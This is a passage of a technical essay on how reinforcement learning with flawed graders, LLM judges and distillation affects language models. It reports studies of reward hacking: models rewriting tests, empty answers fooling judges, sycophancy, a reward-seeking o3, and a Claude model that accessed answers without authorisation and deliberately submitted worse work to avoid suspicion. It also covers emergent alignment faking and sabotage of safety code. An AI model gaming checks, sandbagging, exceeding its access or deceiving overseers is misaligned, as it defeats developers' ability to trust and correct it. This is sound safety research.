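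Even so, the policy didn't learn to exploit the tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The share also didn't grow in 800-step runs with two other small models, although a rise of four percentage points could easily have gone undetected in one of those experiments. The tests had been selecting mistakes the models already made. Zhang sampled programs from the untrained models on the exercises with the most persistent errors. For 9 of 11 such errors, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted programs as among the trained models'.

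Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise from the model and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This predicted which exercises' tests would later reward faulty programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 exercises would have removed about half of the wrongly rewarded programs.

### Judges that accept an empty answer

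*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a much worse failure, which the team noticed when one of its training runs collapsed. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The judge received each question, the policy's response and a reference answer, and had to decide whether the response matched the reference.

During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When the policy later answered 5,000 new questions, 94.26% of its responses consisted entirely of the words "Thought Process:", and another 3% consisted of a promise to solve the problem step by step. The judge rated about 90% of these responses correct.

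The run used a KL penalty with β = 0.01. For scores between 0 and 1, the best policy under that penalty can make an output up to about 10⁴³ times as likely as it was under the reference model, so the penalty offered no practical protection.

Zhao and colleagues then tested other judges with ten meaningless responses, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution". Averaged over five sets of questions, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 66.8% of them, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted 12.6% and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. On ordinary answers, however, the larger Qwen judge agreed with people more closely than the smaller one did, so a developer who chose between them by that measure would have picked the one that was easier to exploit.

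The researchers suspect that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. When they removed the question from the prompt, the larger judge accepted 2.8% of meaningless responses to MATH problems, down from 78.7%, which fits this explanation.

Collapse recurred across repeated training runs in *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025). The researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy against a 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Each run produced 8,000 answers, and they counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong ones. Five of ten runs collapsed on competition mathematics and three of ten on school mathematics. About 88% of the wrongly accepted answers were empty.

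The researchers next fine-tuned the judge to reject short strings that had fooled it or other models. With the improved judge, none of the 20 runs collapsed. On competition mathematics, the average number of wrongly accepted answers fell from 655 to 42, and the policy's true accuracy rose from 15.4% to 19.0%. But Gupta and Joshi report that new searches still found strings that fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time.

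### Why some errors spread

The judge's error applied to almost every question, whereas each of Zhang's errors applied to only one exercise. Suppose a particular wrong program makes up 10% of the answers to one exercise out of 250. It is 0.04% of all the policy's answers, and can reach only 0.4% even if it becomes the sole answer to that exercise. An empty response that starts at 0.04% on every question can grow to 100%. Training also reinforces the empty response on every kind of question, so shared parameters help it spread.

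The wrong programs in Zhang's study had little in common, even within an exercise. Zhang confirmed 55 wrong programs for the most persistent error, and no two were the same. Rewarding one doesn't necessarily teach the model a habit that would help it pass other tests.

An exploit that works on every problem does no harm if the policy never finds it. Li, Wu and Liu also trained their small policy with Omni-Judge, a specialised mathematics grader. Their collection of strings could fool it on more than 99% of competition mathematics problems when a string replaced the whole answer. Most of the successful strings imitated the hidden formatting of a chat. The policy never discovered these, and training did not collapse. Such strings were outside this policy's effective support, but the same grader might have been unsafe with a policy more likely to write them.

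A policy that usually fails also gets a much stronger push towards empty answers than one that usually succeeds. Suppose GRPO samples four answers and the judge wrongly accepts an empty one. If the other three are wrong and the judge rejects them, the empty answer gets a score of about +1.7. If the other three are right, the judge accepts all four and every score is zero. This fits a smaller experiment by Li, Wu and Liu, which trained a policy with 7 billion parameters against the same judge three times. The runs produced 96, 164 and 191 wrongly accepted answers, all below the 200 that counted as collapse.

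However, the policy's ability is not enough to make every grader safe. All five runs collapsed when the small policy was trained with another specialised grader. When a solution stopped before reaching an answer, this grader sometimes invented one and then accepted the solution.

A grader can also become exploitable because the policy changes. In majority-vote training, the policy answers each question several times, and its most common answer is used as the key. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which only 37% of these keys were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Most answers were wrong in different ways, so they usually didn't match the key even when it was wrong too. As training makes a policy's answers more alike, more of its wrong answers match the key. In a run from another study, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the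 reward kept rising.

### A hack learned by imitation

A policy may also learn an exploit from a teacher, and its grader may then reward that exploit. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with an arithmetic game in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its solution in one file, and a test in another file checks it. Because the model can edit both files, it can earn full reward by solving the problem, changing the target, or rewriting the test so that it always passes. The researchers kept a separate, exact check of whether the model had solved the original problem.

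Eight models were first trained directly with reinforcement learning. Two learned to cheat and the other six got better at the game, even though the loophole was open to them throughout.

Before reinforcement learning, those six models were also trained to imitate 15,599 solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI model that occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. Khalifa and colleagues had kept only solutions that passed the test, which is common practice, but a solution can also pass by rewriting the test. About 1.2% of the solutions they kept, or fewer than 200, contained cheating.

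After imitation alone, the models still hardly ever cheated. During reinforcement learning, however, two of the six began cheating in 80 to 90% of their answers and lost much of their ability to solve the problems honestly. Two others cheated less than 20% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B almost never did. At the end of training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 85% of sampled answers, about 70 times the rate in the examples it had imitated.

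The kind of cheating also suggests that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned it from its teacher, o4-mini. After seeing o4-mini's solutions, it cheated almost exclusively by rewriting the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had discovered cheating by itself, always changed the target number.

In a further experiment, the researchers removed the cheating examples before imitation and ran the same reinforcement learning with the same exploitable test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then solved about 78% of the problems and almost never cheated, so the flawed grader did little harm to a policy that had not learned the hack from a teacher. When the cheating examples were included, imitation made the policy likely enough to produce the hack that it appeared during reinforcement learning, and the grader's rewards then made it dominant.

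A low rate of cheating after imitation training is weak evidence of safety. A model that cheats in 1.2% of its answers has a 70% chance of producing the hack at least once in 100 samples, and training with a grader that always rewards the hack can then make it more common.

The share of bad examples may matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B cheated less than 20% of the time after imitating the full set. But when it imitated a smaller set of 2,000 solutions that included 100 examples of cheating, its cheating rate during reinforcement learning rose to about 80%.

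Some of the models also began to cheat on different tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, the share of passing solutions that a monitoring model classified as cheating rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. These solutions typically copied the expected results from the visible tests, a technique the models had not used in the arithmetic game. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit graders. The monitor agreed only moderately to substantially with human reviewers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the increases are large.

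### Two failures in production systems

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In May, the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

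OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests the company used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

This fits the pattern of the judge failures. Users sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy, flattery works in almost any conversation, and the model could already flatter easily. The overall change could be harmful without any response being new or very unusual.

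In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model on coding tasks from the company's real training, choosing ones where cheating was possible. According to Khalifa and colleagues' summary, models that learned to cheat on these tasks later pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged code for safety research, none of which the grader had rewarded.

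MacDiarmid's team had taught the model about the available hacks, either in its prompt or through invented documents. So the hacks were unusually easy to find, as they were for the models that imitated o4-mini. The experiment shows what can happen after a policy learns to cheat, but it is weaker evidence of how likely a policy is to learn to cheat unaided.

Later safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat tests, but it remained misaligned when it acted as an agent. One effective remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but it was much less likely to become misaligned in other ways. This suggests that the harm came partly from what the model learned about its own behaviour, such as that it breaks rules, and not only from the rewarded outputs.

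### Learning to please the grader

A policy can also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, even when its users or developers want something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model gives the same answers as a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

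To test whether a model is reward-seeking, the researchers make two copies of it and fine-tune each on a different set of invented documents about its grader. For example, one set says that the grader rewards completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while the other says the reverse. The researchers then give both copies the same task. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that the copies' behaviour follows what their documents say about the grader.

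They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that did not include safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor it would be honest and could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward task completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
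|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 points. Tests of coding style showed a similar but less consistent trend. In a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests, beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by 86 points on average, compared with 33 in the original model.

The o3 versions had no safety training, so these results don't show how often released models behave like this. The documents also affected more than beliefs about the grader. With the earlier version, both sets reduced promise-breaking to well below its usual rate, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often. But those mentions can't easily explain why the difference between the two sets became so much larger.

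Højmark and colleagues expect more training to strengthen reward-seeking, because trying to score well with the grader helps in many environments. If a model trains on 100 kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one is useful in 1% of the training, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards may be useful in all of it. The Price equation describes this kind of pressure.

Reward-seeking can develop even if the grader makes no mistakes, since a perfect grader gives the same score to a model that seeks reward and one that doesn't. But reward-seeking makes a flawed grader more dangerous. A policy that produces errors at random may need thousands of samples to find one that the grader accepts, whereas a policy that reasons about its grader can look for such errors deliberately. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that one of its Claude Mythos models gained unauthorised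 access to the right answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Ordinary outputs sampled from an earlier version of a model may therefore be a poor guide to which errors a later version can find.

### Do caps on outputs limit dispositions?

A disposition is a tendency that affects a model's behaviour in many situations. The mathematical caps on outputs give little protection against a change in disposition when the outputs involved are already common. For example, if training raised the rate of broken promises from 40% to 87%, broken promises would become only 2.2 times as likely, which best-of-4 would allow. A KL penalty with β at 1 and scores from 0 to 1 would prevent that increase but could still let the rate rise to 64%. In the earlier example, the same penalty held a rare bad output to 0.27%.

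Even the strictest cap would miss some changes. Suppose two policies give every answer to every training prompt with the same probability, so the density ratio between them is 1 on all of those prompts. One could be honest because its developers want honesty, and the other because it expects the grader to reward honesty. They could behave very differently on a new prompt with no grader.

The bound on expected harm has the same gap, because it covers any harm that an output itself causes but not harm from how training on the output changes the model's later behaviour. The sabotage in Anthropic's study is harm of the second kind, because it happened in situations where nobody had trained the model to do it.

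This problem arises only if selection changes the model's parameters. If developers use best-of-n or a quantilizer only to choose among a fixed model's answers, the cap still applies to each prompt and the model can't acquire a new disposition. But they have to generate extra samples every time, and the model doesn't learn to give better answers by itself.

Grading can act only on traits that affect a policy's outputs, which offers some protection. In a simple simulation by Soubki and colleagues, where the policy was just a table of probabilities, a trait that no output displayed could neither spread nor decline. Language models are less predictable because their parameters are shared, and they may display a trait in ways a reader can't see. In the distillation experiments, harmless-looking text was enough to pass on misalignment, and *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that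 a judge's traits can reach a policy through the judge's scores alone. To find out whether training has changed a disposition, developers therefore have to test for it in situations where different dispositions would lead to different behaviour, as Højmark and colleagues did.

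## Corrections the model never receives

Grading only a model's own outputs keeps it from learning some of an overseer's mistakes, but it can also keep the model from learning a correction when the overseer is right and the model is wrong. If the model rarely produces good answers, one round of selection can achieve less, and in repeated training the feedback can stop altogether.

### When every candidate is wrong

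GRPO scores each candidate relative to the others for the same prompt, so a group in which the grader rejects every candidate produces no gradient. Such groups are common on hard tasks. In *Distill Where You Fail* (Han, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the student model failed all eight attempts on about 9,000 of 57,000 difficult mathematics problems, or 16%.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 0.01% of the time, and training samples eight answers each time the question comes up. After the question has come up 1,000 times, the model has produced 8,000 answers, and the chance that at least one was right is 1 − 0.9999⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 55%. In the other 45% of cases, the model has learned nothing about this question from the grader, even if the grader had the correct answer throughout.

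Imitating a demonstration changes a token's logit in proportion to the teacher's probability for the token minus the student's. If the right answer depends on one token that the student picks 0.01% of the time, the first demonstration raises that token's logit by almost the largest amount possible.

Training on other questions can help the model produce the right answer sooner, because the same parameters are used for every question. If this training raised the right answer's probability to 0.1%, the chance of it appearing at least once among 8,000 candidate answers would be 99.97%. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on programming problems that it had failed 32 times in a row. Rewards were rare at first, but the model occasionally wrote correct programs, and these eventually accumulated.

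A flawed grader also has the most influence on very hard questions. If it wrongly accepts 1% of wrong answers, it accepts about 80 of them over the 1,000 visits, while the model produces an average of 0.8 right answers. If the grader's errors are random, those 80 rewards go to many different wrong answers and partly cancel out, but if the errors are systematic, all 80 can go to the same wrong answer.

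Developers can get a signal from groups where every answer is wrong by scoring answers without subtracting the group's average. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, gave every wrong answer a reward of −1, so in a group of eight wrong answers, all became less likely. Suppose this cuts a common wrong answer from 50% to 25% and the other answers keep their relative proportions. Each of the others becomes 1.5 times as likely, so the right answer rises from 0.01% to 0.015%. But the other wrong answers rise by the same factor, because the grader has ruled out only the common one.

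### Does reinforcement learning extend what a model can do?

Researchers disagree about how much this restriction matters in practice. Most measure its effect with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a large k roughly measures how many right answers lie within the model's effective support.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem, the starting version of a 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead of the trained version on one mathematics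 benchmark. On a set of competition problems, the starting model also solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

Accuracy and coverage can move in opposite directions. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 30% to 90% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0.1%. Average accuracy rises from 16% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 61.3%, because the model now usually fails all 256 attempts at the second problem.

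A model with hundreds of attempts can guess the answer to a mathematics problem, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest school problems that the starting model had solved. For 24 of the 25, at least one solution was valid. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

They also tested a model that had imitated reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The imitating model clearly beat its starting model throughout the range of k. This fits the idea that a teacher can supply reasoning that a grader can't, although the two kinds of training also used different amounts of data and computation.

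*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), cited in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), argues that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand the range of problems a model can solve. But more passes through the same problems can reduce it. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 mathematics problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, the model got at least seven of eight answers right in 64% of the training groups, so most of the training went to problems it could already solve.

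Chen and colleagues argue that such totals hide real gains. During ordinary training, the model began to solve some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. When they updated the model only on groups of eight wrong answers, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on the harder benchmarks. This is good evidence that the fall in coverage comes partly from how developers allocate training. It is weaker evidence of new abilities, because a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time, so the starting model may already have been able to solve some of these problems.

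Another reply is that reinforcement learning can combine familiar skills in new ways. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on pairs of problems in which the second requires the answer to the first. On tests that linked three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% for the same model after reinforcement learning on the separate problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found a similar effect in Countdown, the arithmetic game that Khalifa and colleagues adapted. Trained models reused familiar sub-calculations in arrangements absent from their training, though they remained weak on some.

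Reweighting can produce such results if the individual steps are common. Suppose a model gets each of five steps right 10% of the time, so it gets the whole chain right once in 100,000 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises each step to 90%, the model gets the whole chain right 59% of the time. Before that training, each step was already well within the model's effective support, even though the complete answer was far outside it.

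Reinforcement learning doesn't always teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. In *OMEGA* (2025), it greatly improved isolated mathematical skills but didn't improve performance on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. When problems required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *KARL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning let search agents solve tasks beyond the starting model's capabilities. However, the starting model may have been able to solve some of these tasks, because the comparison used only 16 attempts per task, and a model that succeeds 5% of the time fails all 16 in 44% of cases.

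If reinforcement learning can build new solutions from familiar steps, it can probably build new exploits from them too. A model that often opens test files and often edits files may need little training to start rewriting tests. Evidence that grading can teach new skills is therefore evidence that rewarding only a model's own outputs protects less against a flawed grader.

The newest results make the dispute look narrower. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on 120 competition problems before and after reinforcement learning. They also built a hybrid in which the starting model wrote the answer except where the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. At those positions, about 4% of the total, the hybrid used the trained model's choice.

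| Attempts per problem | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The trained model's lead disappeared by 256 attempts, much as Yue and colleagues had found. But with a few of the trained model's choices, the hybrid reached 67.5%, so the training added something useful that the trained model's own pass@256 doesn't capture. The hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the starting model just misses significance. Zhang, Lu and colleagues say this doesn't prove that reinforcement learning created new lines of reasoning, since the hybrid draws on both models.

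Part of the gain was superficial. Making the starting model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% of the improvement in accuracy. Inserting "Wait" by fixed rules, to imitate the trained model's habit of checking its work, made accuracy much worse. The trained model had apparently learned when to stop and check, which a rule about word choice can't reproduce.

Ordinary reinforcement learning seems mostly to make a model more reliable at producing answers it could already find. It can also teach the model to find new answers when easier problems reward the steps those answers require. Most of the experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show where the limit lies for much larger models.

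### Wrong examples followed by a correct grader

Demonstrations can help even when their content is wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) trained OLMo-2-1B, a small language model, to imitate solutions to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. They corrupted between 10% and 100% of the solutions with errors such as a wrong operation or an invented number, and carried each error through the later steps. Some versions had wrong reasoning, some a wrong final answer and some both. The researchers then trained each model with GRPO and an accurate grader.

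Another experiment used tiny sets of short examples that showed little more than the expected layout. The wrong examples contained nonsense such as 655 + 115 = 26. The table gives pass@2 on new problems.

| Examples the model imitated first | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 35.00% |
| Correct solutions | 43.61% | 60.71% |
| Solutions that were all corrupted | 13.80% | about 60% |
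| 8 short examples with correct sums | not reported | 60.93% |
| 8 short examples with wrong sums | not reported | 69.30% |

Imitation passed on the teacher's errors, as in the earlier experiments, and grading then removed nearly all of the damage. Across every kind and amount of corruption, the worst final result was 1.83 points below the result for correct solutions.

The model could recover because it still produced right answers. The corruption had made them rarer without pushing them out of effective support. If all the problems were equally hard, a pass@2 of 13.8% would mean a success rate of about 7% on a single attempt. A group of eight attempts would then contain at least one right answer about 45% of the time, often enough for GRPO to learn from them.

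Reinforcement learning alone did much worse, although it started from a model that had copied no errors. The researchers attribute this to their scoring program, which accepted answers only in an exact format. The untrained model rarely produced that format, but eight examples were enough to teach it. With 32 attempts per problem, the model trained by reinforcement learning alone reached 80.1%, less than ten points behind the other models. So the examples mostly made good answers easier to find and reward.

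Wrong sums probably don't teach a model better than correct ones. Among sets of 8 to 256 short examples, the best set of correct examples led to 69.82% and the best set of wrong ones to 69.30%. The low figure for eight correct examples looks like an exception.

This result is encouraging for developers who have a poor teacher and a good answer key, but it doesn't show what happens with a flawed grader, because the grader rejected the wrong answers that the model had learned from the corrupted solutions. In the Countdown experiment, by contrast, the grader accepted the cheating that models had copied from their teacher, and reinforcement learning made it far more common in some models. If Misra and colleagues had used a key with the same wrong answers as the solutions, reinforcement learning would probably have strengthened the errors instead of removing them. Their study also covers only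 one small model and one dataset, and the errors were too varied for any single wrong answer to spread everywhere.

### Feedback that continues a mistake

On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token, so a group of wrong answers still produces a gradient. But feedback on a wrong answer may not point towards the right one. Suppose a student writes 17 × 6 = 112 and continues. The teacher can give "112" a low probability, which discourages that error. After that, though, the teacher's probabilities describe how to continue a text that contains 112, and a good continuation may keep using the wrong number.

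In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained students only on problems the students often failed. Their main student, Qwen3-1.7B, had a 4-billion-parameter teacher and 904 training problems. The student's probabilities moved closer to the teacher's during training, but accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted. The same software raised a weaker student's accuracy on school mathematics from 43.6% to 48.2%, so a simple programming error is unlikely to explain the failure.

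The student would have benefited from better information than the teacher's comments on its own attempts provided. On 116 problems that it didn't solve reliably, showing it a worked solution raised its accuracy by 26.9 points.

The evidence for a general decline is modest. The main test had only 30 problems, and three runs of one configuration changed accuracy by −20.0, −6.7 and 0 points. Yang and colleagues calculate that, if rises and falls were equally likely, all eight results would go in the same direction 0.8% of the time. But one result came from training with rewards and no teacher, and another from imitating reference solutions. For the five main configurations alone, the chance is 6.3%.

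Han and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a student of the same size. On-policy distillation worked better on the 9,000 problems the student failed than on all 57,000. It worked best on about 2,000 of the failed problems that the teacher solved in all eight attempts.

The two students started from different levels, which may explain much of the disagreement. On the 2024 AIME, Han's student was right 12% of the time before training, compared with 40 to 47% for Yang's, which could write longer answers. Han's student therefore had more to gain from a teacher's general habits. Yang and colleagues also chose problems by how often the student failed, without requiring the teacher to solve them. Distillation from failed attempts can evidently work, but a developer should check that the teacher can solve the problems and that the student's accuracy rises along with its agreement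 with the teacher.

Agreement with a teacher can be a misleading signal even when it accurately reflects what the teacher would do. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation*, prove that moving one of the student's choices towards the teacher's can lower the expected reward. Suppose a student picks equally often between a clever method, which works for it 20% of the time, and a plain one, which works 60% of the time. Its accuracy is 40%. If it learns to pick the clever method 90% of the time, as its teacher does, but doesn't get any better at carrying it out, its accuracy falls to 24%.

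Let A be the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for a choice to the student's, and let Q be the student's chance of success after that choice. For a small move towards the teacher, the reward changes in proportion to the covariance of A and Q over the student's choices. If the teacher tends to prefer choices that the student can't complete, the covariance is negative and the reward falls.

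Xu and colleagues propose using a grader to weight each of the teacher's corrections. If an answer is right, the teacher's approval of a token counts for more and its disapproval for less. If the answer is wrong, the reverse applies. Compared with standard on-policy distillation, the method raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks by 3.5 points for a student with 1.7 billion parameters and by 2.4 points for one with 4 billion.

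The student still writes all of the text, so this adds no new way for a teacher's errors to enter. But they can still enter as they do in standard on-policy distillation, and a flawed grader could now strengthen them by approving answers that contain them.

### Letting the teacher write part of the answer

Several methods train the student partly on its own outputs and add help where it gets stuck. Methods that supply the missing answer more directly can also supply a wrong answer more directly.

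Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, let a student model start fixing a software bug and then hand the work to a stronger expert model at a random point in the first 30 turns. The expert finishes the fix, and the student trains only on the expert's part, and only if the finished code passes the tests. The student can therefore learn to recover from situations that its own mistakes create, which a demonstration written entirely by the expert may never include.

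A 32-billion-parameter student trained on 961 of these corrected runs and 2,000 ordinary expert demonstrations solved 40.0% of the problems in a standard test, compared with 36.0% when trained on 3,000 ordinary demonstrations. The expert wasn't told that another model had written the beginning of each run, so it could in principle have continued the student's mistake. But any such run was removed if its code failed the tests, a safeguard that token-by-token feedback lacks.

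With this method, the teacher's errors can again reach the student almost unhindered, because the student imitates whatever the expert wrote in a successful run. The tests check only the result, so some runs passed even though a model had reread the same files over and over. These runs made up only 3.6% of the larger student's data, but leaving them in reduced its score from 40.0% to 36.4%. A 7-billion-parameter student trained without filtering them out did worse than it had before training.

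Han and colleagues use the teacher more sparingly. Their method uses ordinary GRPO whenever at least one candidate is right. If all the candidates are wrong, the teacher gives feedback on them, weighted by its own success rate on that problem. The student also imitates a correct solution written by the teacher. Their smallest student averaged 55.4% accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 51.6% for GRPO alone and 51.4% for GRPO with distillation on every problem.

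This limits imitation to fewer problems, but on those problems it can still introduce an error that the student would never have made. A wrong answer key is especially harmful because the grader's verdicts determine both when the teacher is used and which of its solutions the student imitates. With a wrong key, the grader rejects every right answer from the student, which looks like complete failure, and the student then imitates any teacher solution that matches the key.

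A model given hints still writes its own answers. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues added either pseudocode or the key idea to each training problem and then used ordinary grading. If a hint raised the chance of a right answer from 0.01% to 5%, the chance of getting at least one right answer in a group of eight would rise from 0.08% to 34%. In their experiment, the model could solve about 60% of 64 training problems after 60 to 70 steps with hints, compared with 170 without. The model trained with hints did about as well as the one trained without them on translated or reworded versions of those problems, but worse on different problems.

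The student is never trained to reproduce the hint, so a wrong hint does little harm unless the grader accepts the answers it leads to. In that case, the hint has made an exploit easy to find. Anthropic's researchers used this effect deliberately by describing hacks to a model in its prompt.

Mixing demonstrations directly into training is the simplest and least restrictive remedy. A small proportion of imitation doesn't guarantee a small effect, since a 5% share of forward KL was enough to pass on the early-closing error. Demonstrations can also teach skills that generalize less well. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues trained a model to about 60% on the training problems in two ways, by imitating reference solutions and with GRPO. On unrelated problems, the imitating model stayed at its original 22%, while the GRPO model reached 35%.

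Both results support using demonstrations only for what the model can't find by itself. In the study by Misra and colleagues, that was mainly the layout of an answer, and eight examples were enough. A new method of proof might require far more demonstrations, each of which could contain an error that the grader doesn't catch.
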